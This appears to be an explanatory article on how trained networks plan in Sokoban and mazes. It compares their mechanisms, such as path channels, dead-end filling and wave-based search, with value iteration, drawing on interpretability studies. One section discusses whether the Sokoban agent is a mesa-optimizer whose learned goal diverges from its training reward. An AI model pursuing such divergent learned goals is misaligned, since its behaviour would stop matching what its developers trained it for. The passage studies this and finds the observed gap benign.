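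Only the short-term channels compete. If the long-term channels competed too, a push planned for now would erase a different push planned for later on the same square.

### Part by part against a Bellman backup

The table compares this mechanism with exact value iteration for a single box.

| | Bellman backup | DRC |
|---|---|---|
| Stored at each square | Expected discounted reward | Strength of a planned push in each direction |
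| Where spreading starts | The target | The target and the box |
| At a junction | The maximum over moves | Directions inhibit each other until one is left |
| At a wall | The move is impossible, so no value passes | A negative signal stops the route and can run back along it |
| With several boxes | One value for every joint arrangement | A separate route for each box, with later pushes in long-term channels |

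A path channel resembles a Q-value more than the value of a square, because it applies to one square and one direction. But path channels and Q-values combine information about later moves differently. Suppose a box pushed right lands on a square where continuing right leads to a wall and turning up leads to the target. A Bellman backup uses only the best continuation, so the push right gets the full discounted value of turning up. The DRC adds the signals from both continuations, so the wall can weaken the signal for pushing right even though that push starts a route to the target.

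That difference also explains why value iteration doesn't need to prune. Value spreads into a blind alley from its open end and falls with each square, so a robot that follows the values leaves the alley if it starts there and otherwise never enters. But if the network plans a chain of pushes into the alley, it has to undo that mistake.

When there are several boxes, storing a separate route for each takes far less memory than storing a value for every arrangement of the boxes, but the network must then resolve conflicts between routes and choose an order for the boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues do not know what determines when the network switches from one box to another. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and returns to the first, which can save walking.

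### A long route with a head start

The strongest evidence against value iteration comes from a version of the head-start test. Taufeeque and colleagues made a level in which a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. They wrote both routes into the network's starting activations, leaving each two squares short. The network extended both and chose the longer one.

With a discount of 0.9, value iteration would give the first push of the long route a value of 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28 and the first push of the short route a value of 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53. The head start could hide this difference only for a while. Walking does not easily explain the choice either, because if each turn adds two moves, the long route would need at least three fewer turns to match the short one.

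When the short route had two squares left to fill in and the long route had three, the network chose the short route. The number of missing squares therefore mattered more than the total length. In an ordinary level, no squares are filled in at the start, so a short route usually connects first and suppresses the other routes. The network can therefore select short routes without storing their lengths.

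Two squares were missing from each route, so distance alone could not determine which one won. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the result to straight extension, which brought the long route to the target with higher activation. The shape of the last few squares probably determined the outcome. One could check this by building a level where the short route has the straight finish. If total length plays no part, the short route should then win for the same reason the long one did here.

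This was one handmade level with artificial activations, but Bush and colleagues had seen similar behaviour without writing anything into the network. They let a plan form and then removed a wall to open a shorter route. The plan switched to the new route in three of their five examples. For the other two, they suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching.

The timing fits that idea. The plan switched in both levels where the wall disappeared after the first move, in one of the two where it disappeared after the second, and not in the one where it disappeared after the third. Five chosen examples cannot establish a pattern, and the plots for the last case cover only about nine ticks after the change. But given enough time, value iteration should have switched the plan in all five levels.

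When Bush and colleagues instead added a wall across a planned route, the network found another route in all five of their examples, so it can change a plan after completing it. A new obstacle sends a negative signal into the route that breaks it up, but a new opening sends nothing that would weaken the old route.

### Fading on large levels

On boards much larger than those used in training, routes stop growing after 10 to 15 squares because their activation fades. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network failed a 16×16 level with a zigzag corridor. They then multiplied by 1.2 the weights that each layer applies to its own previous output and to the output of the layer below. Without further training, the network then solved that level and similar ones of up to 25×25 squares. The route also grew much farther on a 40×40 version of the level with the blind alley.

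The output layer fits only 10×10 boards, so a small probe chose the moves on these levels. The probe agrees with the original output layer on 77.9% of moves, so it could have caused some of the failures on large boards. But the plots show the plan itself fading, and the same probe succeeded once the weights were larger.

A signal that weakens with every square looks a lot like discounting. If each extension multiplied the strength by 0.8, 11% would be left after 10 squares and 4% after 15. Raising the factor by 20%, to 0.96, would leave 54% after 15 squares. No single factor applies throughout the real network, because of its gates and squashing functions, but the example shows why a modest change in the weights can have a large effect on how far the signal travels.

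Taufeeque and colleagues write that the values in the path channels "do not capture plan length at all". Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with fading, because a signal that has weakened over 15 squares carries some information about the distance. Fading could even favour short routes, since a stronger signal wins the competition. The statement makes more sense for completed routes on boards of normal size, where each square keeps renewing its own activation and the squashing functions limit how large it can get. The activation could then be about equally strong along the whole route.

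In value iteration, by contrast, the differences between squares are permanent, and the robot needs them to find its way. The head-start experiment suggests that the DRC does not use fading in this way, since the 13-square route was at no disadvantage against the 7-square one. But the researchers had written most of both routes in by hand, so the signals had not travelled the full distance and may not have faded as they normally would.

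One could measure this directly by letting the network complete straight routes of 4, 8 and 12 squares, waiting for the activations to settle and comparing their strength at the box. Under discounting, the strength should fall by the same factor with each additional four squares. If fading only limits growth, the three strengths should be nearly equal. A settled long route might also be weakest in the middle, because it grows from both ends, whereas values fall steadily from the target to the box.

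For now, fading looks more like a limit on how far the network can plan than a way of ranking plans, whereas a discount does both.

### Whether the channels hold values

The study's June 2025 title included the phrase "a transition model and value function". Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path activations act like a value function because they determine which branch survives and when the network abandons a route. The activations also pass good and bad signals along a route, as a Bellman backup passes values.

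That is a looser sense of "value" than in value iteration, where the number predicts future reward. The activations here behave more like a score for whether a route is still viable. During training, each move reduced the reward by 0.1, so a longer solution was worth less, but the researchers say the path channels do not reflect this penalty. They suspect that the network estimates total reward for the whole board separately, by counting active squares in the path channels. If so, the network has access to the length of a plan but does not use it in the competition between routes.

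The researchers have since become more cautious about the term "value function". The study appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, under its present title, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. In the new abstract, Taufeeque and colleagues drop the term and describe the kernels as "part of a learned transition model" and the procedure as "planning-like". In the conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues refer to "sort of a value function". They have changed what they call the activations, since their account still includes pruning and competition.

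### Whether the agent is a mesa-optimizer

The slides still present the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. The team had already called it one before knowing the mechanism, in *Pacing Outside the Box*, the post that announced the trained network. The main reason was that the network played better with extra time to compute. In its 2024 paper, however, the team doubted that the network searched.

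The later findings make search more plausible. The network builds alternative routes, drops those that run into walls and picks one of the rest. It does this for one box at a time and mostly for fragments of routes, so it does not compare complete solutions to a level the way a chess program compares lines of play.

Whether the DRC is a mesa-optimizer depends on the definition. The slides' definition requires only that the system optimises a goal and is the product of an optimiser. The DRC fits that fairly well, since its plans keep joining boxes to targets in levels unlike any in training. Hubinger and colleagues also require the system to represent its objective explicitly. The DRC has channels that mark the targets, but nobody has found a place where it scores a plan against the objective of filling them. Its standard for a good plan is spread over the signals that start routes, stop them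 and make them compete. It is still unclear whether the DRC meets this stricter definition.

The preference for whichever route connects first is a small example of the gap between learned goals and training reward that worries Hubinger and colleagues. In ordinary levels the first route to connect is usually a short one, so the preference and the reward agree, like the two goals in the red-door example. They differ when a long route has a head start and connects first. The agent then wastes some moves, but the boxes still reach their targets. Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference benign, and these experiments give no evidence against that.

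### One network in detail

This account comes mainly from a single trained network, and even there it is incomplete. The extension kernels show a clear pattern when many are averaged, but for pushes down, most individual kernels do not show it. The choice of route also sometimes changes when the agent starts one square away or an obstacle has a slightly different shape, even when the difference does not affect which route is best. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain these changes.

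Four more DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random starting weights, had 28 to 36 planning channels each, compared with 38 in the main network by the same count. All four had kernels that extend routes forward and backward, and most had directions that inhibit each other. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, although nobody has repeated the pruning or head-start experiments on these networks.

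There is less evidence from other networks. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a residual network that plays Sokoban and, from preliminary probes, in a DRC that plays a simplified Pac-Man, but they did not trace how either network builds its plans. Sokoban may also favour building plans from both ends, because every level shows where routes must start and where they may finish. In a game without visible targets, a network would have nothing to plan backward from.

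## Maze networks trained without planning structure

Exact value iteration is impractical in Sokoban, so unsurprisingly the DRC learned a method that needs less computation. In a maze, value iteration needs only one value per cell. If training tends to lead general networks to value iteration, it should be easiest to find in mazes. Yet the best-understood maze network appears to use a procedure without values, and the mazes it was trained on largely explain why.

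### A network that can run for longer

*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) trained this network on images of 9×9 mazes with black walls, white corridors and coloured squares for the start and the goal. The network outputs a second image, which should be white along the route and black everywhere else.

One convolution layer turns the maze image into a grid with 128 channels. A block of layers then updates the grid repeatedly, using the same weights each time, and three more layers turn the result into the output image. At every iteration the block also receives the original maze image, a feature that Bansal and colleagues call recall. No part of the network is reserved for rewards, values or moves.

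The training discourages the network from learning behaviour that depends on how many iterations it has already run. It first runs the network for a random number of iterations without recording gradients. The network then continues from that state and has a second random number of iterations to reach the solution, with at most 30 iterations across both runs. The loss is a weighted sum of the error after these two runs, with weight 0.01, and the error after an ordinary run of 30 iterations, with weight 0.99.

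With more iterations, the trained networks solved much larger mazes. They found the route in 97% of 59×59 mazes on average. This fell to 83% without the random starting points, and without recall the networks failed completely. On 201×201 mazes, 2,000 iterations were enough to solve 74 out of 100, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464.

Not every training run produces a procedure that scales so well. *NeuralSolver* reports ten new runs of the same design, which averaged 91% on 59×59 mazes with a standard deviation of 27 points. Nine nearly perfect runs and one almost complete failure would give about these figures. A finding about one trained network may therefore not hold for another with the same architecture and training data.

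### Filling dead ends

The output image after each iteration gives some idea of how the network works. On a 33×33 maze, the outputs of one network trained on 9×9 mazes suggest roughly the following procedure:

1. Find the dead ends, which are open squares with walls on three sides. Mark the start and the goal positive and all other dead ends negative.
2. Spread each mark along its corridor.
3. At a junction, wait until marks have arrived along every corridor but one.
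4. If they are all negative, mark the junction negative. If any is positive, mark the junction positive. Either way, continue along the remaining corridor.

This is a form of dead-end filling, although the textbook version spreads only negative marks. Positive marks can make the method faster, but they need an extra rule. If the marks from the start and the goal both reach a junction before a long blind alley has filled, step 4 sends a positive mark into the alley, and the network must correct it later.

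Suppose a junction has the start two squares to its west, the goal five squares to its east and a blind alley of three squares to its south. If textbook dead-end filling blocks one square per iteration, it finishes after three. Value spreading from the goal takes seven sweeps to reach the start. The running time of dead-end filling depends on the depth of the deepest side branch, not on the length of the route. A route of 60 squares whose deepest side branch is eight squares takes eight iterations.

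The training mazes suit this procedure because they are trees, with no loops, so a network never has to compare the lengths of two routes. It only has to decide whether each square is on the route, which doesn't require a value for each square. The random stopping points in training also favour a procedure that finishes early, but only weakly, because they have a small weight in the loss.

The pictures are weak evidence because they cover 40 iterations on a single maze and show the output, not the activations that produce it. Other procedures could produce similar pictures. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), which describes an earlier version of these networks, shows an output with two routes leaving the red square at the fourth iteration and only the correct one at the seventh. The wrong route might have been an alley the network had not yet filled, but any procedure that gradually rejects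 wrong routes could produce the same sequence.

A better test would use mazes with equally long routes but side branches of different depths. A network that fills dead ends should take more iterations when the branches are deeper, whereas branch depth should make no difference if the network performs value iteration.

### Mazes with loops

On a tree-shaped maze, all correct procedures give the same answer, so correct answers cannot show which procedure a network uses. Knutson and colleagues therefore removed walls at random to create loops. They compared the outputs of Bansal and colleagues' network with those of dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops.

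The network's output was identical to that of dead-end filling in 98.8% of mazes, including many where dead-end filling gives the wrong answer. The network left whole loops in its output, even when run for more than 30 iterations. If it had been following values, it would have taken the shorter way around each loop, as in the earlier example of a ring with two routes. Knutson and colleagues also point to earlier evidence that the network and dead-end filling agree from one iteration to the next, not just in the final output.

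Random openings also create loops away from the route, joined to it by a single corridor. No sensible route visits such a loop, but dead-end filling leaves it in the output. A network that only identified connections between the start and the goal would not need to keep it. The high rate of agreement suggests the network usually kept these loops too.

The match fails when the start is not at a dead end, as it always was in training. When Knutson and colleagues allowed the start to have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would have solved all of them. Accuracy fell further with each additional neighbour, and many of the errors were at the start or next to it.

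Errors of this kind would occur if positive marks spread from the start. A start at a dead end has only one exit, which must be on the correct route, but from a start with three exits the marks would also spread into two wrong corridors. This does not explain every failure, since some outputs lacked large parts of the route.

#### Recovery from the wrong activations

Bansal and colleagues did something close to the head-start test. They ran the network on one 13×13 maze for 50 iterations, then replaced its activations with those from a different maze. The networks with recall recovered and solved the maze in the input image. They also recovered when the experimenters set all the activations to zero.

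Textbook dead-end filling could not recover from such a swap, because it never reopens a blocked square, and some squares blocked in the first maze would be on the route in the second. Rechecking each square would not be enough, since a corridor square between two wrongly blocked neighbours still looks like a dead end. The network must have some other way to reopen these squares, perhaps a positive signal from the start or the goal. Its final outputs closely match those of dead-end filling, but it must reach them by a somewhat different process.

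Value iteration also predicts recovery, so this test alone would have suggested the wrong procedure. The outputs on mazes with loops are much stronger evidence against value iteration.

#### Whether the activations settle

Bansal and colleagues saw the changes between iterations shrink and concluded that their networks converge to a fixed point. But their maze network usually ends up alternating between two states while its answer stays correct. Knutson and colleagues ran it for 3,000 iterations on 100 mazes of each size, then followed its activations for another 400 iterations. The activations reached a fixed point in 15 of the 9×9 mazes and in none of the mazes from 19×19 to 59×59. At each of those larger sizes, 88 to 100 of the mazes ended in the alternation.

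Exact value iteration with a discount below one converges, so the network's whole state can't be a value map, because the state alternates. Some channels could still hold a constant value map while others alternate.

The activations of a second network, from Anil and colleagues, settled on every maze, but the network made more mistakes on the largest ones. Its outputs look like dead-end filling with pieces of the route missing, so they seldom match exactly. Settling is evidently a poor guide to whether a network solves its mazes.

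#### Training on loops

If a network doesn't need to compute values on tree-shaped mazes, training it on mazes with loops might lead it to compute them. Knutson and colleagues retrained the network on 9×9 mazes in which each closed connection had a small chance of opening. When that chance was 1%, accuracy across all their test mazes rose sharply. A 9×9 maze has 16 closed connections, so even a 1% chance put a loop in about 15% of the training mazes.

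But the retrained networks did worse on large mazes than networks trained only on trees, and Knutson and colleagues could not match their outputs to any known algorithm. Exact value iteration would have kept working on larger mazes, given enough iterations. The networks may still have learned a rough version that works only over short distances. Knutson and colleagues could not rule this out because they judged these networks by their outputs and did not look for values inside them.

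### Learned search beside hand-coded search

A neural cellular automaton allows a more direct comparison. It updates a grid by repeatedly applying a single convolution layer, and it is simple enough that a person can choose its weights by hand. In *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata*, Earle, Togelius and colleagues (2023) wrote weights for breadth-first search and also trained similar networks from scratch.

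In the hand-coded version, signals flood the open tiles from the start and the goal at the same time. Each tile counts the updates since a signal first reached it. When the two floods meet, the network starts drawing the route there. It extends the route to neighbouring tiles that the signal reached one update earlier, which have a count higher by one. Repeating this step traces a shortest route back to the start and the goal.

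The training maps were 16×16 grids with randomly placed walls, so many of them must have had more than one route. The best networks drew the exact target route on about 97% of new maps of this size. According to Earle and colleagues, these networks search differently from the hand-coded method. Activation spreads from both the start and the goal, weakening slowly with distance. It then grows stronger on tiles that connect the two and fades elsewhere.

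Like the hand-coded search, the learned procedure works from both ends. Its fading signal resembles a discount, while its strengthening of whole routes is closer to the Sokoban agent's plan extension. Earle and colleagues suggest that a tile may need to store the direction of the neighbour a signal came from. They based their description of the procedure on pictures of the activations and did not change the activations to test how the network uses them.

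The average training route was only nine tiles long, so there may have been little need for the networks to learn an exact search. In another experiment, Earle and colleagues kept making the training maps harder, and the average route grew to about 24 tiles. The networks then scored 97.2 on 32×32 maps instead of 90.1, on a scale where a blank output scores 0 and a perfect one 100. It is unclear whether the harder maps led to a different procedure or a more accurate version of the same one.

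### Transformers on Maze-Hard

The recurrent reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 use transformer blocks or similar layers instead of small local kernels. They are often tested on Maze-Hard, which has 1,000 training and 1,000 test mazes of 30×30 cells. The model has to mark a shortest route through each maze. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters and two stored states. It updates the low-level state several times for each update of the high-level state, and repeats this process for up to 16 steps.

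HRM finds most of its routes almost immediately. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) finds that the marked route is largely stable after the first step. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that when HRM solves a maze, it nearly always does so very early. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) finds that the hidden states also change most at the first step.

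In a network with small kernels, such speed would rule out a wave that advances one cell per iteration. It rules out little in HRM, because each step contains several updates and attention is not limited to neighbouring cells. The wavefront tests from earlier sections depend on local kernels and would have to be redesigned for such a model.

To find where HRM stores the route, Rodrigues and Kang replaced one of its states with the corresponding state from a different maze. Replacing the low-level state at step 4 or later reduced the share of valid routes by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the last step, when it reduced the share by 26 points. The low-level state therefore seems to store the route, and the high-level state seems to matter most for writing it out.

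They also trained linear probes on both states. A probe on the high-level state at the last step could tell with 95.7% accuracy whether the marked route was valid. Removing the probes' directions from the activations changed the output no more than removing random directions, so the model does not appear to depend on those directions. Some probe scores are also less impressive than they look. A probe for whether HRM had solved the maze exactly was right 77.5% of the time, but the model's published success rate is 74.5%, so always answering "solved" would do almost as well.

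Rodrigues and Kang don't describe any probe for the distance to the goal, so their results give little evidence about whether HRM computes values. They describe HRM as repeatedly refining a stored solution. That description fits the replacement experiments, but it is also compatible with several procedures for finding the first version of the route.

Some behavioural evidence suggests that HRM is not an exact planner. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* reports that HRM's accuracy improves when the researchers also run it with the start and goal swapped and combine the answers. Swapping them does not change which routes are shortest, so an exact planner would gain nothing from this, except perhaps a different choice between equally short routes. HRM must therefore solve some mazes from one end but not the other.

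*Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) describes different behaviour in a model that reads 39×39 mazes and outputs the list of moves. As the model predicts the route, its attention moves along a path through the maze, as if tracing the route square by square. Attention shows only where the model takes in information, so the model could be finding the route as it goes or following directions it has already worked out. The model got every move right in 61.6% of new mazes, compared with 37.4% for the design it builds on.

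### A hand-built wave with a perfect score

A designed planner outperforms the trained models on Maze-Hard. In *The Lagrangian Brain*, He and Wu (November 2026) reported 100.0% for a planner derived from their theory of how the brain handles constraints. For comparison, they list published scores of 74.5% for HRM, 85.3% for the Tiny Recursive Model and 86.73% for a probabilistic version of the Tiny Recursive Model.

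The planner activates the goal cell, and the activity spreads outward as a wave. An inactive cell becomes active when a neighbour is active, and then cannot reactivate for a while. The wave leaves a slowly decaying trace in each cell it passes. Once the wave reaches the start, the planner builds the route by repeatedly moving to the neighbour with the lowest trace, which is the one the wave passed earliest.

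He and Wu used the training mazes only to choose where the wave starts (at the goal) and how to rank directions when two moves are equally good. The rest of the procedure is a form of breadth-first search, which always finds a shortest route on a fully visible map, so the perfect score follows from the design. The same rule also solved all their test mazes of up to 240×240 cells.

The traces closely resemble a value map. Suppose every trace starts at 1 and loses a tenth of its value at each step, and the start is ten moves from the goal. When the wave from the goal reaches the start, the trace is 1 there, 0.9 one move closer to the goal, and 0.81 two moves closer. Values discounted at the same rate would fall in the opposite direction, away from the goal. A probe for distance would work perfectly on this planner, even though the planner computes no rewards and takes no maximum over action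 values.

As a control, He and Wu removed the wave and kept only local rules about which 3×3 patterns can occur along a route. This version found no routes, so these local rules are not enough without a signal from a distant part of the maze.

The gap between 100% and 86.73% shows that the trained models do not carry out an exact search correctly on every maze. They might use a different procedure, or run a similar wave that sometimes goes wrong or stops too early. Ties could also account for part of the gap. He and Wu fitted the order of directions to match the stored routes, and a trained model that marks a different but equally short route may count as wrong.

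A perfect score would not have shown which procedure a network used, either. In Knutson and colleagues' tests, Bansal and colleagues' network solved every tree-shaped maze with a dead-end start when given 3,000 iterations, apparently without comparing distances.

### Trained networks that match a hand-built planner

The clearest case of convergence comes from neuroscience. In *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) built a planner by hand, which they call a spacetime attractor, and compared it with ordinary recurrent networks trained on similar problems. The planner has one unit for each combination of a place and a number of moves ahead, so it represents a route as a series of active units, one for each future move.

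Let $r_{\delta i}$ be the activity of the unit for being at place *i* after δ moves. When the network has settled, its activity satisfies

$$r_{\delta i}\;\propto\;e^{\beta R_{\delta i}}\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,r_{\delta-1,j}\Big)\Big(\sum_k A_{ki}\,r_{\delta+1,k}\Big)$$

Here $R_{\delta i}$ is the reward for being at place *i* at that time, and β sets how strongly rewards count. $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the robot can move from place *j* to place *i* and 0 otherwise. The first sum represents whether the robot can reach *i* from where it plans to be one move earlier, and the second represents whether it can go on from *i* to where it plans to be one move later. Since the terms are multiplied, a unit is active only if both conditions hold.

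The second sum resembles a Bellman backup because it brings back information from the places reachable in one move, but it adds their contributions instead of taking the best one. The first sum has no counterpart in value iteration, where the value of a cell does not depend on where the robot is. As a result, activity concentrates on a single route instead of covering the whole maze as a value map does.

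In the study's hardest task, every place has a random reward between −1 and 1 that changes at every time step, so the best plan may give up an immediate reward for a larger one later. Jensen and colleagues trained recurrent networks to output the best next move, with a penalty on large activations and weights. The training did not specify how the networks should represent later moves.

The trained networks resembled the hand-built one in several ways. Linear probes could decode the planned location at each future time, even for starting locations absent from the probes' training data. A probe for the location two moves ahead also kept working as the agent moved, so the stored plan shifts forward by one position with each move.

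Jensen and colleagues then measured the connections between the directions that represent consecutive moves. The strengths of these connections correlated at 0.91 with the true map of possible moves and at 0.72 with the maps of other environments. Much of the agreement is probably due to features that all the maps share, but the true map fits clearly better. The networks had learned a transition model in their weights, although the architecture had no part set aside for one.

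When the walls changed from trial to trial, the networks learned to use the wall input to suppress planned moves through walls, so the same weights could work in every maze. CALVIN, Ishida and Henriques's planner, has availability scores that suppress such moves by design.

The trained network does not fully match the hand-built one. When Jensen and colleagues stimulated a single place on the second-best route strongly enough, the trained network switched its whole plan to that route. When the stimulation stopped, it returned to the better route, but the hand-built network stayed on the worse one. In this respect the trained network is more like value iteration, whose final state does not depend on its initial state.

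In a public review of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, a reviewer objects that most of the planning may already be in the input, since the network receives the reward for each place at each future time. The objection has some force, because an input organised by place and time makes it easier to learn a plan organised the same way. But the input does not contain the plan. The network still has to find a sequence of legal moves with a high total reward, and moving to the highest reward at each step is not the best policy.

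Results from other networks in the study suggest that the form of the input is not enough to produce the match. Jensen and colleagues also trained networks on two simpler tasks, one with a goal that stays in one place and one with a goal that moves during the trial. They could test each network on the other tasks, so the inputs presumably had the same form. The networks trained on the simpler tasks did not reliably learn an explicit plan of future locations, and they failed when the rewards changed everywhere at every step. They solved their own tasks in some other way, with smaller weights and less activity, which Jensen and colleagues did not identify.

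The task with a fixed goal is the most like an ordinary maze, and the only one where value iteration needs just one value per cell. These simpler networks are therefore the natural place to look for a value map.
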